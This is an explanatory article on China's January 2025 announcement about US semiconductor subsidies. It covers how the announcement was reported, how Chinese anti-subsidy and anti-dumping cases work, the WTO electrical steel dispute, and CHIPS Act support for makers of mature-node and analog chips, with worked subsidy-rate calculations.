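# China's investigation of US semiconductor subsidies

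## What China announced in January 2025

On 16 January 2025, a reporter asked China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM), which receives, investigates and rules on trade complaints, about cheap American chips. A spokesperson said Chinese chipmakers had complained that the Biden administration was giving US chip companies large subsidies, and that those companies were selling older kinds of chip in China at low prices. The ministry called the complaint reasonable. It said the industry had a right to apply for a trade case, and that investigators would review applications and open investigations under the law. MOFCOM had not opened an investigation, but news outlets in China and abroad reported the statement as a Chinese investigation of US semiconductor subsidies, and some described it as already under way.

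### The chips in question

Chipmakers group manufacturing processes into generations called nodes and label each with a figure in nanometres. The smaller the figure, the newer the process and the more circuitry it fits on a given area of silicon. Mature-node chips, also called "legacy" or "foundational" chips, come from the older generations. The usual cut-off is 28 nanometres and above, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Response to USTR Section 301 Trade Investigation* (2025), a summary of the US industry lobby's submission to the US government.

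These chips are cheap and fairly easy to make, and almost every electrical appliance and vehicle contains some. They time washing machine cycles and control car windows and airbags. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024) on Chinese chip policy also names medical devices and defence systems among their uses, which helps to explain why the US government treats their supply as a matter of national security.

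The January complaint concerned mature-node chips in general. It was broader than the anti-dumping case that MOFCOM opened the following September, which covers only certain analog chips. Analog chips handle continuous signals, such as the voltage in a phone charger or the sound in a pair of earphones, while digital chips work in ones and zeros. Many mature-node chips are analog, but "mature-node" refers to how a factory makes a chip, so a digital chip such as the controller in a microwave oven can also be mature-node.

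The complaint concerned mature chips, also called legacy chips, rather than the advanced processors that companies use to train AI models, a distinction made in DW's *China to start probing US exports of 'mature chips'* (2025). Washington restricts sales of those processors to China, and President Biden had unveiled new export rules for them three days before the MOFCOM statement. In the same week, Beijing was therefore objecting that the United States would not sell it advanced chips and that American firms were selling it mature chips too cheaply. Industry analyst Ma Jihua said in a longer Global Times report reposted by Fudan University, Song (2025), *China to probe US exports of legacy chips*, that some US companies had halted sales of advanced chips while dumping legacy chips on the Chinese market.

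### Who complained, and of what

The spokesperson attributed the complaint to the "relevant domestic chip industries", as Global Times' *Chinese chip industry has right to file application* (2025) puts it in English, and named no company, product or price. Two trade bodies issued statements the same day. The more important was the China Semiconductor Industry Association (CSIA), whose board consists of executives from the country's largest chip companies, according to *China probes US chip subsidies over harm to Chinese mature node chipmakers*, a wire report in the freight trade paper AJOT. The CSIA criticized the CHIPS Act, the 2022 US law that funds grants and a tax credit for building chip factories in the United States, which AJOT puts at $52.7 billion. It said the law violates the basic principles of a market economy and has disrupted the global supply chain.

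Global Times' *China's chip industry group voices firm support* (2025) reported that the CSIA also said it backed "both domestic and foreign" chip companies operating in China. Foreign firms with factories in China also compete with imports from the United States, so they may want the same protection as Chinese firms.

The other body, the China Chamber of Commerce for Import and Export of Machinery and Electronic Products, complained of direct funding, tax incentives and other policy measures, and asked MOFCOM to assess the industry's concerns and investigate, according to Global Times' *Chinese business group supports chip firms to safeguard rights* (2025). Global Times' accounts of the chamber and CSIA statements include no import figures or lost sales, and in January the chipmakers did not publish any evidence they had shown the ministry.

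They alleged that the US government pays part of chipmakers' costs, which lets the chipmakers charge less in China, and that Chinese rivals then lose sales or have to cut their own prices. Trade lawyers would divide this into two complaints, one about subsidies and one about dumping, and the distinction affected what followed.

A subsidy is financial help from a government that benefits a firm, such as a grant towards a factory, a tax credit or a loan on easy terms. Dumping means exporting a product at a price below its normal value, which is usually its price in the exporter's home market. Suppose a US company sells a voltage regulator for $1.00 at home and $0.80 in China. It is dumping by 20 cents a chip, whether or not it received public money. If instead a grant paid for much of the company's factory and the company charges $0.80 everywhere, it is not dumping, because its home and export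 prices match. But China may have grounds to offset the subsidy with an extra import duty, called a countervailing duty. In both cases, investigators must also find injury, meaning material harm, or the threat of it, to the domestic industry making the like product.

The "low prices" cited in the ministry's statement are therefore weak evidence of dumping or subsidies. A chip can be cheap in China because demand has slumped, or because Chinese producers cut their prices first and the Americans followed. To make a dumping case, the Chinese chipmakers would need to compare the prices of American chips in the United States and in China. A subsidy case would require tracing public money to the companies that make the imported chips, which is difficult if a grant went to a factory that has yet to ship anything. The spokesperson did not address these points, and did not need to at that stage.

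### The ministry's wording and the headlines

English versions of the spokesperson's reply differ on how firm the promise was. The first Global Times article says that if the industry files an application, the authority will assess it and will initiate investigations as required by law. An article in the same newspaper a few hours later says the authority will initiate investigations "if deemed necessary". *China to investigate U.S. exports of legacy chips* (2025), from the state news agency Xinhua, drops the "if" and keeps the "will". Song uses "could". All the versions put a review before any investigation and stress the industry's right to apply, which suggests that it had not yet done so.

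It is unclear whether anyone had applied for an investigation by 16 January. According to Global Times, the reporter asked this, and the spokesperson answered that the industry had "reported concerns". State broadcaster CGTN's *Ministry of Commerce* (2025) mentions a request from domestic companies for anti-dumping and anti-subsidy investigations, but places it in the remark that prompted the spokesperson's reply. In China Daily, *China to investigate US exports of mature chips at low prices* (Wang, 2025) said that China would launch a probe "in response to domestic industry's application", then ended by quoting the spokesperson on the industry's right to file one. *China to Investigate U.S. Chip Subsidies, Suspected Legacy Chips Dumping* (2025), from the market research firm TrendForce, makes the strongest claim, that applications "have been submitted". TrendForce relied on the Commercial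 Times, which relied on Global Times, but the Global Times articles from that evening do not contain the claim. The CSIA's phrasing, that the industry wished to apply, is probably the best guide. Chipmakers had lobbied the ministry and wanted a case, but no formal application had become public.

Some headlines were bolder, presenting the investigation as already under way. Inside Trade's *China launches subsidy investigation over U.S. legacy chip support* (2025) begins by reporting that the ministry "will review petitions". Bloomberg's *China Begins Probe Into US Chip Grants, Alleged Dumping* (2025) first says that China "will investigate", then two sentences later that the probe "was begun". Other outlets used the future tense, including the regulatory news service MLex in *China to launch probe into US exports of mature-process chips, Mofcom says* (2025).

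Xinhua's opening sentence said the ministry "would launch a probe", and CGTN and China Daily used nearly the same words. Foreign editors who wrote "will investigate" were therefore following China's state media, so it would be unfair to blame only careless editing. The reading was also plausible, because the ministry had publicly called the complaint reasonable and reminded the complainants of their right to file, which came close to inviting an application. But nobody had grounds to claim that a probe had begun. Ma, the analyst, seems to have understood this on the day, since he spoke of how confident China would feel "if it does start such a probe".

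The announcement came days before Biden left office. His administration had just tightened its export rules, and the US trade representative's office had opened its own investigation of Chinese chip policy in December (USTR, 2024). Bloomberg Law called the Chinese response potentially one of Beijing's strongest retaliatory moves against American technology sanctions. On the same Thursday, a MOFCOM spokesperson also said that China would "in due course" tighten export controls on goods with civilian and military uses. Both statements warned of action without committing the ministry to a date, which may have appealed to it.

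### Why an announcement is not an initiation

A trade case starts with its initiation, the published decision that formally opens the case and starts its legal deadlines. Normally a domestic industry first files an application with evidence, and the authority checks that the application meets the legal criteria. Exporters learn from the decision which of their products are at issue and how long the inquiry should last. If investigators rule against them, China may impose duties on those products, as the US Commerce Department's Office of Trade Remedy Compliance explains in *China Initiates Antidumping Duty Investigation into Analog Chips*.

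On 16 January 2025 the spokesperson identified no applicant and listed no products, and DW noted that Beijing did not say when the probe would start or how long it would take. AJOT suggested that firms such as Intel, which sells mature-node chips in China, might be affected. MOFCOM gave more detail when it opened an anti-dumping case on US analog chips in September 2025. According to MLex's *China's Mofcom launches anti-dumping probe into certain US analog IC chips* (2025), the Jiangsu Semiconductor Industry Association petitioned on 23 July and the ministry announced the case on 13 September, with an expected end date a year later. MOFCOM said then that it had reviewed the application and found that it met the criteria for initiation, but the January statement included no such finding. No anti-subsidy case on US chips appears to have followed the January announcement.

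The statement of 16 January did not raise the duties that Chinese appliance makers paid on American chips, or require their US suppliers to answer a questionnaire. Such an announcement can still influence buyers who fear that duties are coming. Chinese industry associations, including the CSIA, had already urged companies in December to be cautious about buying US chips, and the public threat of a trade case gave purchasing managers another reason to look for a local supplier. It is not known how many did so because of the statement.

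The announcement is sometimes wrongly dated to October 2026, apparently because a news index stored an old article again that month. The article, Ahmad (2025), *China Investigates U.S. Semiconductor Subsidies Over Market Harm*, appeared in Thailand's Chiang Rai Times on 17 January 2025. No new Chinese subsidy investigation of US chips from October 2026 has come to light, and MOFCOM's known notices on American trade from that autumn deal with other matters. In September the ministry extended an anti-dumping case on US and Mexican pecans (新华网, *商务部：延长对原产于墨西哥和美国的进口碧根果反倾销调查期限*, 2026). Later that month it extended two investigations into US trade barriers, which cover limits on high-tech exports to China but are not subsidy cases (Xinhua, *China extends trade barrier probes into U.S. actions to Dec. 27*, 2026). The only anti-subsidy notice, from November, keeps existing duties on American n-propanol,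 an industrial solvent (中新网, *商务部：对原产于美国的进口正丙醇继续征收反补贴税*, 2026).

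## How a Chinese anti-subsidy investigation works

An anti-subsidy application from the chipmakers would have fallen under China's Regulations on Countervailing Measures, in force since January 2002. These closely follow the SCM Agreement, the World Trade Organization (WTO) treaty on subsidies and the duties that offset them, which binds both China and the United States. The WTO's *Notification of Laws and Regulations under Article 32.6 of the Agreement* (2002) gives the regulations in English. At first, one Chinese body examined subsidies and another examined injury. The State Council, China's cabinet, gave both jobs to MOFCOM in its *Anti-Subsidy Regulations of the People's Republic of China (revised in 2004)* (2004).

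China can impose a duty only after MOFCOM finds that the imported product benefits from a specific subsidy, that the Chinese industry making the like product has suffered injury, and that the subsidised imports caused the injury.

### Subsidy, injury and cause

In law, a subsidy normally has two parts, a financial contribution by a government and a benefit to the recipient. The contribution can be a grant, a loan, uncollected tax, an injection of capital, a loan guarantee, goods or services that the government supplies (other than general infrastructure), or goods that it buys. It also counts if the government tells a private body to make the payment. The SCM Agreement's definition, reproduced in the US Trade Compliance Center's *Multilateral Agreements On Trade In Goods*, is nearly identical. A grant towards a chip factory is a direct transfer of money and a tax credit is uncollected revenue,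 so MOFCOM would have little trouble with either at this step.

A company receives a benefit when it gets better terms than the market would have offered. The full amount of a grant counts as a benefit, because a commercial lender would have required repayment. For a loan, the benefit is only the interest the company saves. If a company borrows $100 million from the government at 3% when a commercial lender would have charged 5%, the benefit is $2 million a year.

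The subsidy must also be specific, meaning the government limits it to certain companies, industries or places. A tax cut open to every business in the country is not specific. A subsidy that depends on exporting, or on buying domestic goods instead of imported ones, automatically counts as specific. MOFCOM may also look at how many companies receive the subsidy and how it is divided among them, so it can challenge a scheme that is formally open to all but mostly helps one industry.

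MOFCOM had to argue specificity at length in a recent case on European dairy products. Under one scheme, EU countries could pay farmers extra for producing any of 21 (later 19) listed kinds of produce, including milk. The EU argued that any farm meeting objective conditions could claim the payment. In its final ruling, in February 2026, MOFCOM replied that those conditions set the size of the payment, while the list determined who was eligible. Specificity should be easier to show for a law that funds only chip factories, since the law names the industry.

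MOFCOM must end the case if the subsidy is less than 1% of the product's value, or less than 2% if the product comes from a developing country. A large company with a modest grant could fall below this threshold once investigators spread the money over everything it sells.

Injury can mean material harm to an industry, the threat of such harm, or material delay in setting an industry up. Investigators look at whether subsidised imports have risen sharply, either in absolute terms or relative to Chinese production and consumption. They also examine whether the imports undercut domestic prices (sell for less), depress them (push them down) or suppress them (prevent a rise that would otherwise have happened). Other factors include the state of the Chinese industry and the exporting country's capacity and stocks. A finding of threat has to rest on facts and "not merely on allegation, conjecture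 or remote possibility". That would matter for American factories that have received public money but not yet shipped chips, because a complaint about them could only concern a threat.

Causation is often the hardest finding to defend. Weak demand, or having built too many factories, can hurt an industry even while subsidised imports are on sale. The regulations forbid MOFCOM to attribute injury from other factors to the subsidy, so it has to separate their effects from the subsidy's and explain how it did so.

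### Getting a case opened

Any domestic industry, or a person or organisation acting for it, may apply in writing for an investigation. The application must describe the imported product, name the known exporters and give the volume and value of Chinese output. It must also contain evidence on all three findings, considerably more than the chipmakers had made public in January 2025.

An application must have enough support from Chinese producers to pass two tests set by the regulations. Its supporters must account for more than 50% of the combined output of producers that support or oppose it, and for at least 25% of all Chinese output of the like product. For example, if companies making 30% of the country's voltage regulators support an application, companies making 20% oppose it and the rest stay silent, it passes because supporters have 60% of the output of companies that took a position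 and 30% of the total. If companies making 20% supported it and none opposed it, it would fail the 25% test.

Some industries can easily show that the applicants represent enough of domestic production. When Chinese potato starch makers applied for a case against the EU in 2010, the applicants represented about 99% of national output, according to MOFCOM's preliminary ruling. Chipmakers would first have to agree on which product the case covers. "Mature-node chips" includes goods as different as voltage regulators and microwave controllers, and the regulations define a like product as one identical to the import or closely resembling it, so applicants would probably have to choose a narrower category. The regulations also make an exception for producers that import the product themselves or have ties to its exporters, so an American company's factory in China might not count as part of the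 domestic industry.

MOFCOM has 60 days to check an application and decide whether to open a case, though it can take longer in special circumstances. Before it decides, it must invite the exporting country's government to discuss the alleged subsidies, but the talks do not give that government a veto. Anti-dumping cases do not require this step because they concern companies' prices, not government policy.

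In special circumstances, the ministry can also open a case without an application if it has sufficient evidence of a subsidy, injury and a causal link between them. The lack of a known application in January 2025 therefore did not by itself legally rule out a case. The ministry would still have had to publish a decision and invite Washington to consult.

### From questionnaires to a ruling

Once MOFCOM publishes its decision to open a case, it has 12 months to finish, plus an extension of up to six months in special circumstances. According to MOFCOM's final ruling, a case on American distillers' grains, an animal feed left over from making ethanol, ran from 12 January 2016 to 11 January 2017. The dairy case took nearly the full 18 months, and it is probably a better guide to a chip case because it also involved many companies and several layers of government.

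Two Chinese dairy associations applied for an investigation on 29 July 2024. MOFCOM invited the EU to consult on 7 August, met its representatives a week later and opened the investigation on 21 August, well within the 60-day limit. It chose to examine subsidies over the 12 months to March 2024 and injury from January 2020. The applicants added more subsidy schemes in November, after another round of consultation.

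Dozens of European companies registered to take part, so the ministry picked three corporate groups as a sample. In October it sent separate questionnaires to governments, exporters, Chinese producers and importers. The SCM Agreement gives foreign companies and governments at least 30 days to reply, and the ministry allowed extra time. The EU, the companies and the Chinese applicants spoke at the ministry's hearing in March 2025.

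Investigators then checked the answers on site. They visited three Chinese dairy companies in the spring, French and Italian officials and companies in July, and the European Commission and Belgian and Dutch officials in September. A foreign government may refuse such a visit, but refusing is risky because MOFCOM may decide on the "facts available" if a company or government withholds necessary information or obstructs the inquiry. Those facts are whatever evidence MOFCOM has, which may well come from the applicants.

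The dairy case also covered the EU's basic income payments, which farmers receive by the hectare, whatever they grow. The EU argued that a scheme open to farmers in general could not be specific to dairy. MOFCOM asked how the money was divided among types of farm. It considered the answers incomplete, and during the visits EU and French officials would not let investigators into the payment databases. The ministry then used the figures it had. Dairy farmers received over 11.3% of the payments in Italy and made up over 13% of recipients in France, and MOFCOM ruled this a disproportionate share for one of 24 farm sectors. This reasoning is weak because the sectors are very different in size, so an equal split is a poor measure of a fair share. But the EU made it harder to contest by not supplying better figures. US officials would face a similar choice about whether to cooperate if Chinese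 investigators asked for confidential files on grants to chip companies.

MOFCOM publishes a preliminary ruling on all three findings. If it finds a subsidy and resulting injury, China may impose provisional measures, under which importers pay a cash deposit or post a bond. These measures cannot begin until 60 days after the case opens and cannot last more than four months. Under a 2013 MOFCOM notice, the deposit equals the customs value times the security rate, times one plus the import value-added tax rate. For chips worth $1,000, a 10% security rate and 13% value-added tax, the deposit is $113.

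The ministry can choose not to ask for deposits, or ask for them long after a case opens. In a 2021 preliminary ruling on certain glycol ethers, which are industrial solvents, it calculated a 16.8% subsidy rate for Dow and all other US exporters but imposed no provisional measures, citing only the circumstances of the case. In the dairy case, importers did not have to pay deposits until 23 December 2025, 16 months after the investigation opened.

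After a preliminary ruling, the parties can comment and ask for a further hearing. MOFCOM's 2018 hearing rules allow 30 days for such a request. In the dairy case, the EU made its request on the 32nd day, and the ministry rejected it. Before the final ruling, MOFCOM must disclose the essential facts on which it will rely.

### Duties and how they end

If the final ruling confirms all three findings, MOFCOM proposes a duty to the State Council Tariff Commission, which decides whether to impose it. Customs then collects the duty from importers, so Chinese appliance makers that import American chips would bear the immediate cost. Each investigated exporter gets its own rate, which may not exceed the subsidy that MOFCOM found. China can also apply the duty to goods that entered under provisional measures and, in some cases where imports surged beforehand, to goods that entered up to 90 days before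 those measures. If an importer's deposit exceeds the final duty, customs refunds the difference, but it cannot collect a shortfall.

A case can also end in an undertaking, in which the exporter agrees to raise its prices or its government agrees to limit the subsidy, and MOFCOM suspends or closes the case. China Law and Practice's *State Council, PRC Countervailing Regulations (Revised)* (2004) noted that the revision allowed the ministry to take the public interest into account when considering undertakings. When several European dairy companies offered undertakings, the Chinese applicants objected that the products were too varied for anyone to set and police a minimum price, and MOFCOM concluded that the offers did not meet the legal requirements. Chip companies would face the same objection, since some sell thousands of different parts.

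Duties last for up to five years. China can extend them if a review finds that the subsidies and injury would probably continue or return. A review must finish within 12 months, and the duties can stay in place until it does. Companies can ask for an earlier review if their circumstances change. Anyone who disagrees with a final ruling can ask for administrative reconsideration or sue in a Chinese court.

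### How the other instruments differ

An anti-subsidy case is one of several ways MOFCOM can act against American trade practices. The anti-subsidy regulations and the other three measures in the table are all based on China's Foreign Trade Law, which the legislature revised effective March 2026.

| Type of case | What MOFCOM examines | What it must establish | What China may do |
|---|---|---|---|
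| Anti-subsidy | Government support for an imported product | A specific subsidy of at least 1%, injury and a causal link | Impose a duty up to the amount of the subsidy, or accept an undertaking |
| Anti-dumping | An exporter's price in China against its normal value | Dumping of at least 2%, injury and a causal link | Impose a duty up to the dumping margin, or accept a price undertaking |
| Anti-discrimination | Foreign bans, restrictions and similar measures against China | That the measures discriminate against China in trade | Take "corresponding measures" |
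| Trade barrier | Foreign policies that obstruct Chinese trade or investment | That a policy amounts to a barrier | Hold talks, start a WTO dispute or take other appropriate measures |

Anti-dumping cases are the most similar to anti-subsidy cases. The State Council's *Anti-dumping Regulations of the People's Republic of China* (2005) require the same kind of injury, and the timetable is similar. The main practical difference is that anti-dumping investigators can work from companies' own prices and costs and do not need records from the US government. This makes an anti-dumping case easier to bring for chipmakers whose real grievance is the price of imports. China may run both kinds of case on one product, but WTO rules prevent it from charging both duties to offset the same export subsidy.

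An anti-discrimination inquiry has much looser rules. Article 10 of the Foreign Trade Law allows China to respond "according to the actual situation" when another country discriminates against it in trade. The article has no injury test, no minimum threshold and no formula limiting the response. Article 7 of the older text published by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, is almost identical. This kind of inquiry suits a complaint about export controls or tariffs, where there may be no imported product to put a duty on. It is poorly suited to a complaint about cheap imports, because they could be just as cheap for buyers in other countries.

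In a trade barrier investigation, MOFCOM usually studies obstacles that Chinese companies face abroad, such as import bans or licensing rules. Its 2005 rules allow six months for the investigation, with a possible three-month extension. The first response they list is negotiation, and a finding does not lead directly to a duty.

The looser instruments are legally riskier. A countervailing duty is lawful under WTO rules if the ministry has followed the SCM Agreement, but a country that retaliates on its own judgement may be breaking its WTO commitments. Article 51 of China's revised law allows "corresponding measures" when a treaty's dispute system cannot function properly and China loses benefits as a result, but Chinese law does not determine what the WTO permits.

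### The electrical steel dispute

China has already lost a WTO case over countervailing duties on an American product, grain-oriented electrical steel, which is used in the cores of power transformers. Prusa and Vermulst's *China – Countervailing and Anti-dumping Duties* recounts how Chinese steelmakers applied for anti-dumping and anti-subsidy cases against US producers in 2009. MOFCOM ruled for the steelmakers on both in April 2010. The countervailing duties ranged from 11.7% to 44.6%. The two American companies that took part, AK Steel and Allegheny Ludlum, received rates near the bottom of the range, and every other US exporter received the top rate.

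Most of the subsidy that MOFCOM found came from government purchasing. "Buy American" laws require many public projects to use American steel, and the ministry reasoned that they let steelmakers charge the government more than the market price. It also found that low-priced American and Russian steel had depressed and suppressed Chinese prices and so injured the domestic producers. (The Russian steel was part of the anti-dumping case only.)

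The United States requested WTO consultations on 15 September 2010, according to USTR's *Countervailing and Anti-Dumping Duties on Grain Oriented Flat-Rolled Electrical Steel*. The dispute became DS414. Antidumping.vn's *Dispute Settlement DS414* records that a panel circulated its report on 15 June 2012. The panel ruled for the United States on nearly every point.

The first problem was that MOFCOM opened the case on several American programmes although the application lacked sufficient evidence that they were subsidies covered by the SCM Agreement. An investigating authority must assess the evidence for each programme before it starts an investigation, and cannot let strong evidence on one make up for weak evidence on another.

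The panel also rejected how MOFCOM had used facts available. AK Steel and Allegheny Ludlum had not supplied all the sales data the ministry wanted, so it assumed that the government purchasing programmes covered 100% of their sales, despite evidence in the record that this was untrue. When a company withholds information, investigators may fill the gap, but only with something that fits the facts. The panel rejected the 44.6% rate for all other exporters too. MOFCOM had justified applying it by saying that these companies had not cooperated, though it had never contacted them directly.

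The Chinese applicants submitted confidential information without adequate public summaries, so the American companies could not answer it properly. MOFCOM also failed to disclose the price comparisons behind its finding that the imports were cheap.

Most of the injury case rested on that finding, and China's appeal centred on it. China argued that the SCM Agreement required MOFCOM, at this stage, only to consider whether Chinese prices had fallen or failed to rise, and that MOFCOM could leave the question of whether the imports were responsible to the later analysis of causation. The WTO's Appellate Body disagreed in October 2012. It held that investigators must consider whether the subsidised imports help to explain what happened to domestic prices, and cannot simply point to the two occurring together. This was a problem for MOFCOM because in early 2009 Chinese producers' prices had dropped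 far more steeply than the price of the imports said to have depressed them.

The finding of a causal link relied on the price finding, so it failed too. The panel also found that MOFCOM had not adequately explained why the injury was not due to Chinese steelmakers' large expansion of capacity or to steel imports from countries outside the investigation. China did not appeal that point.

WTO members adopted the rulings in November 2012, but MOFCOM issued a new determination in 2013 that kept the duties in place. The United States challenged that determination too, in the proceeding that Carlson (2016) summarises. USTR's *Executive Summary of the Oral Statements of the United States of America* (2014) dates from a hearing in October 2014. A panel again ruled against China in July 2015, but the duties had already expired that April, at the end of their normal five-year term. The United States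 had won both disputes, but its exporters faced duties for the whole period, and the WTO does not award compensation for past losses.

### Where a chip case could fail

The steel rulings suggest that an application about "US chip subsidies" in general would be open to challenge from the start. MOFCOM would need evidence on each grant or tax credit, including evidence that it benefited the chips China was importing. If the US government refused to hand over its grant files, MOFCOM could use other evidence, but it could not assume that a subsidy to one of a company's factories benefited all of the company's chips equally.

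Price comparisons would be harder than for steel. Chips differ in function, quality and order size, and a fall in the average import price may only mean that customers bought more of the simpler chips. MOFCOM would have to compare similar chips and then determine whether the American ones explained the change in Chinese prices. The panel's objection about capacity would probably come up again, because Chinese companies have been building mature-node factories quickly. A ruling that did not separate the effect of that expansion from the effect of imports would repeat a mistake for which China has already lost a case.

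Losing at the WTO may not worry Beijing much, though. The steel duties ran their full term despite two defeats there. Since December 2019, the Appellate Body has had too few members to hear appeals, so a government that loses before a panel can leave the dispute unresolved by appealing.

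## The US subsidies at issue

Companies negotiate CHIPS Act grants with the US Commerce Department, while any eligible company can claim the act's tax credit. The credit is worth considerably more than the grants to Texas Instruments, the largest maker of analog chips, though the grants have had more publicity. Chinese investigators would have to count both and work out how much each company had received by the time its chips were on sale in China.

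### How the money reaches a company

Congress provided $39 billion to help companies build, expand or modernise chip factories in the United States, and another $11 billion for research. Up to $6 billion of the manufacturing money can back loans and loan guarantees of up to $75 billion. Congress later reserved $3.5 billion for Secure Enclave, a programme to supply advanced chips to the military and intelligence agencies. Foreign companies can also apply, provided they spend the money in the United States, according to *Commerce Needs Plan to Meet CHIPS for America R&D Requirements* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office.

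The Commerce Department first signs a preliminary memorandum of terms with applicants it thinks are likely to succeed. It then examines their proposals in detail and negotiates final awards. The department signed its first preliminary memorandum in December 2023 and announced its first final award in September 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026). A memorandum does not guarantee an award. In June 2026, 12 companies that had signed one apparently still had no final contract.

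Even a final award sets only the maximum a company can receive. The department normally pays after the company proves it has reached a milestone, such as finishing a building, installing equipment or reaching a minimum level of production. By April 2026 it had paid $13.1 billion, which GAO puts at about 42% of the money awarded. News reports on a single grant may therefore give the amount proposed, awarded or paid.

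Most of the grant money is for advanced chips. By the end of January 2025 the department had awarded $30.7 billion to 19 companies. About 59% was for the most advanced logic chips, which include processors, and 20% for the most advanced memory chips. Only 10% was for current-generation and mature-node chips. That is about $3.1 billion, compared with the $52.7 billion usually quoted for the whole act. Loans matter even less to this complaint. The department has awarded $6.8 billion in loans to three companies, none of which is Texas Instruments, GlobalFoundries, Microchip or Analog Devices.

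A company can claim the tax credit without negotiating with the Commerce Department, and Congress set no limit on the credit's total cost. The original text of the U.S. Code's *Advanced manufacturing investment credit* gives a company back 25% of what it invests in buildings and equipment for making chips or chipmaking machinery. Offices do not qualify. The company claims the credit for the tax year in which it puts the property into use.

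Congress raised the rate to 35% in July 2025. The new rate covers property that companies put into use after 31 December 2025, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code. A company that started up $1 billion of new equipment in December 2025 would get $250 million. Waiting until January 2026 would raise that to $350 million, even if the company had bought the equipment long before.

A company can benefit in full from the credit even if it owes little tax, because it can choose to have the credit treated as tax already paid. A company with a $250 million credit and a $100 million tax bill would pay no tax and receive a $150 million refund.

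The credit does not cover property whose construction begins after 31 December 2026. A bill introduced in May 2025, *H.R. 3204* (U.S. Congress, 2025), would have extended the deadline to the end of 2030, but the law that passed in July changed only the rate. Companies that start building by the deadline can claim the credit when they finish, so this support will continue for some years afterward.

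### Support for mature-node and analog chipmakers

Texas Instruments won a final award of up to $1.6 billion in December 2024, less than a month before the Chinese complaint. The award supports three factories in Sherman, Texas, and Lehi, Utah. The company must reach milestones to receive the money, and the government can reclaim it in some circumstances. Texas Instruments' 2025 annual report (*Form 10-K*) shows that the company had received only $75 million of this direct funding by the end of that year.

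The tax credit is much larger than the grant. By the end of 2025, Texas Instruments had reduced the recorded value of its factories and equipment by $4.51 billion to reflect CHIPS Act support it had received or expected to receive. Even if that sum includes the entire grant, at least $2.9 billion of it must come from the tax credit.

The cash is also arriving faster. Texas Instruments' *Form 10-Q* (2026) puts the benefit for the first half of 2026 at $1.4 billion, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined. About $1.1 billion came as payments and the rest as lower taxes. At the end of June, the company expected about $2.2 billion more.

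GlobalFoundries, which makes chips that other companies design, won a final award of up to $1.5 billion in November 2024 for factories in New York and Vermont. This award and the Texas Instruments award together roughly equal the $3.1 billion for current-generation and mature-node chips.

GlobalFoundries has since won research funding as well. In *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS R&D Award with GlobalFoundries* (2026), NIST, the Commerce Department agency that runs the programme, announced up to $375 million, mainly for a factory to make quantum computing chips. According to NIST, the company also signed a letter of intent in July 2026 for up to $300 million to develop optical connections for AI processors. Neither project has much bearing on the price of chips such as washing machine controllers.

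Microchip, which makes microcontrollers and analog chips, appears to have reached only preliminary terms. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed giving it about $162 million, and the company paused its application late that year.

Analog Devices is an obvious example of what the Chinese chipmakers were complaining about, because it announced preliminary terms on 16 January 2025, the same day as the MOFCOM statement. It had signed four non-binding memoranda for up to $105 million in total, but had not been awarded or paid any of this money. It is also missing from GAO's list of companies that won awards between August 2025 and mid-July 2026, so it probably had no final award by then.

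Analog Devices and Microchip could still claim the tax credit on their American factories. Investigators who looked only at grants would miss it.

### Changes to the programme since January 2025

President Trump told Congress in March 2025 to get rid of the CHIPS Act. Congress kept it and raised the tax credit four months later, while the administration began renegotiating the grants. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in June that a grant of "4% or less" of a project's value seemed more appropriate. The chipmakers TSMC and Micron brought their grants below that share by promising to invest more, even though Micron's grant rose by $275 million. By July 2026, the Congressional Research Service had found no manufacturing award that the government had publicly cancelled or reduced.

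The government has also begun taking shares in companies it funds. In August 2025 it agreed to release $8.9 billion to Intel in return for a 9.9% stake. Of this, $5.7 billion came from Intel's manufacturing award, which Intel could now receive without reaching the original milestones. The other $3.2 billion came from Secure Enclave. GAO found that the department has since considered whether a company would offer equity when deciding how much to award. GlobalFoundries said in August 2025 that the government had not taken a stake in it.

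Equity would complicate a Chinese subsidy case because, unlike with a grant, the benefit is only what the government pays for the shares beyond what a private investor would have paid. If the shares Intel gave the government were worth $8.9 billion, Intel could argue that the exchange included no subsidy. Chinese investigators might answer that no private investor would have made such a deal, or that Intel already had a right to much of the money.

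New manufacturing awards have moved away from ordinary chips. Between August 2025 and mid-July 2026 the department funded nine projects at five companies, seven of them for materials such as rare earths and magnets. The largest recipient, USA Rare Earth, won $277 million in direct funding and $1.3 billion in loans. Bosch's $225 million award is more relevant to the Chinese complaint. It will help the German company make silicon-carbide power chips, which are used in cars and industrial equipment, in California.

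The research programme changed more. The department cancelled awards worth $7.8 billion of the $11 billion research budget and has since offered money to individual companies. In May 2026 it announced planned funding for quantum computing companies, including up to $100 million for Rigetti, and required a minority stake in each (NIST, 2026).

On 22 October 2026 the US government announced up to $389 million for four more companies. The Chinese financial site 中金在线's *美国政府再出手强化芯片供应链！拟投入3.89亿美元支持功率半导体与关键材料研发* (2026) gives the breakdown. Two nuclear fusion companies, Helion and Commonwealth Fusion Systems, would get up to $175 million and $85 million for power electronics and related technology. Vertical Semiconductor would get up to $73 million to develop power chips for AI data centres, and Sibelco up to $56 million to purify quartz, a material used in chipmaking. The government would receive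 non-voting minority stakes.

Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD, 4 şirketin çip ve kritik malzeme çalışmalarına 389 milyon dolar destek* (2026) reports that four companies had signed only letters of intent for CHIPS funding, although Evertiq's *US to provide up to $389 million in CHIPS awards* (2026) uses the word "awards". The money is for research and would be very hard to connect to the mature-node chips that Chinese companies had complained about almost two years earlier.

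### Working out a subsidy rate

Investigators express a subsidy as a percentage so that they can compare it with the price of a chip. They divide the benefit for one year by that year's sales of the products that benefited. A grant towards a factory helps the company for as long as it uses the factory, so investigators normally spread the grant over the life of the assets.

If Texas Instruments had received its full $1.6 billion grant and investigators spread it over ten years, the benefit would be $160 million a year. Dividing that by the company's 2025 revenue of $17.68 billion would give a subsidy rate of about 0.9%, just under the 1% minimum for a Chinese case.

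But the result changes a good deal with the assumptions. The table also shows the rate for the full $4.51 billion by which Texas Instruments had written down its assets. That figure covers both the tax credit and direct funding, so adding the $1.6 billion to it would count some money twice.

| Support and sales counted | Spread over 5 years | Over 10 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.6 billion grant, all sales | 1.8% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
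| $1.6 billion grant, analog sales only | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0.6% |
| $4.51 billion of support, all sales | 5.1% | 2.6% | 1.3% |
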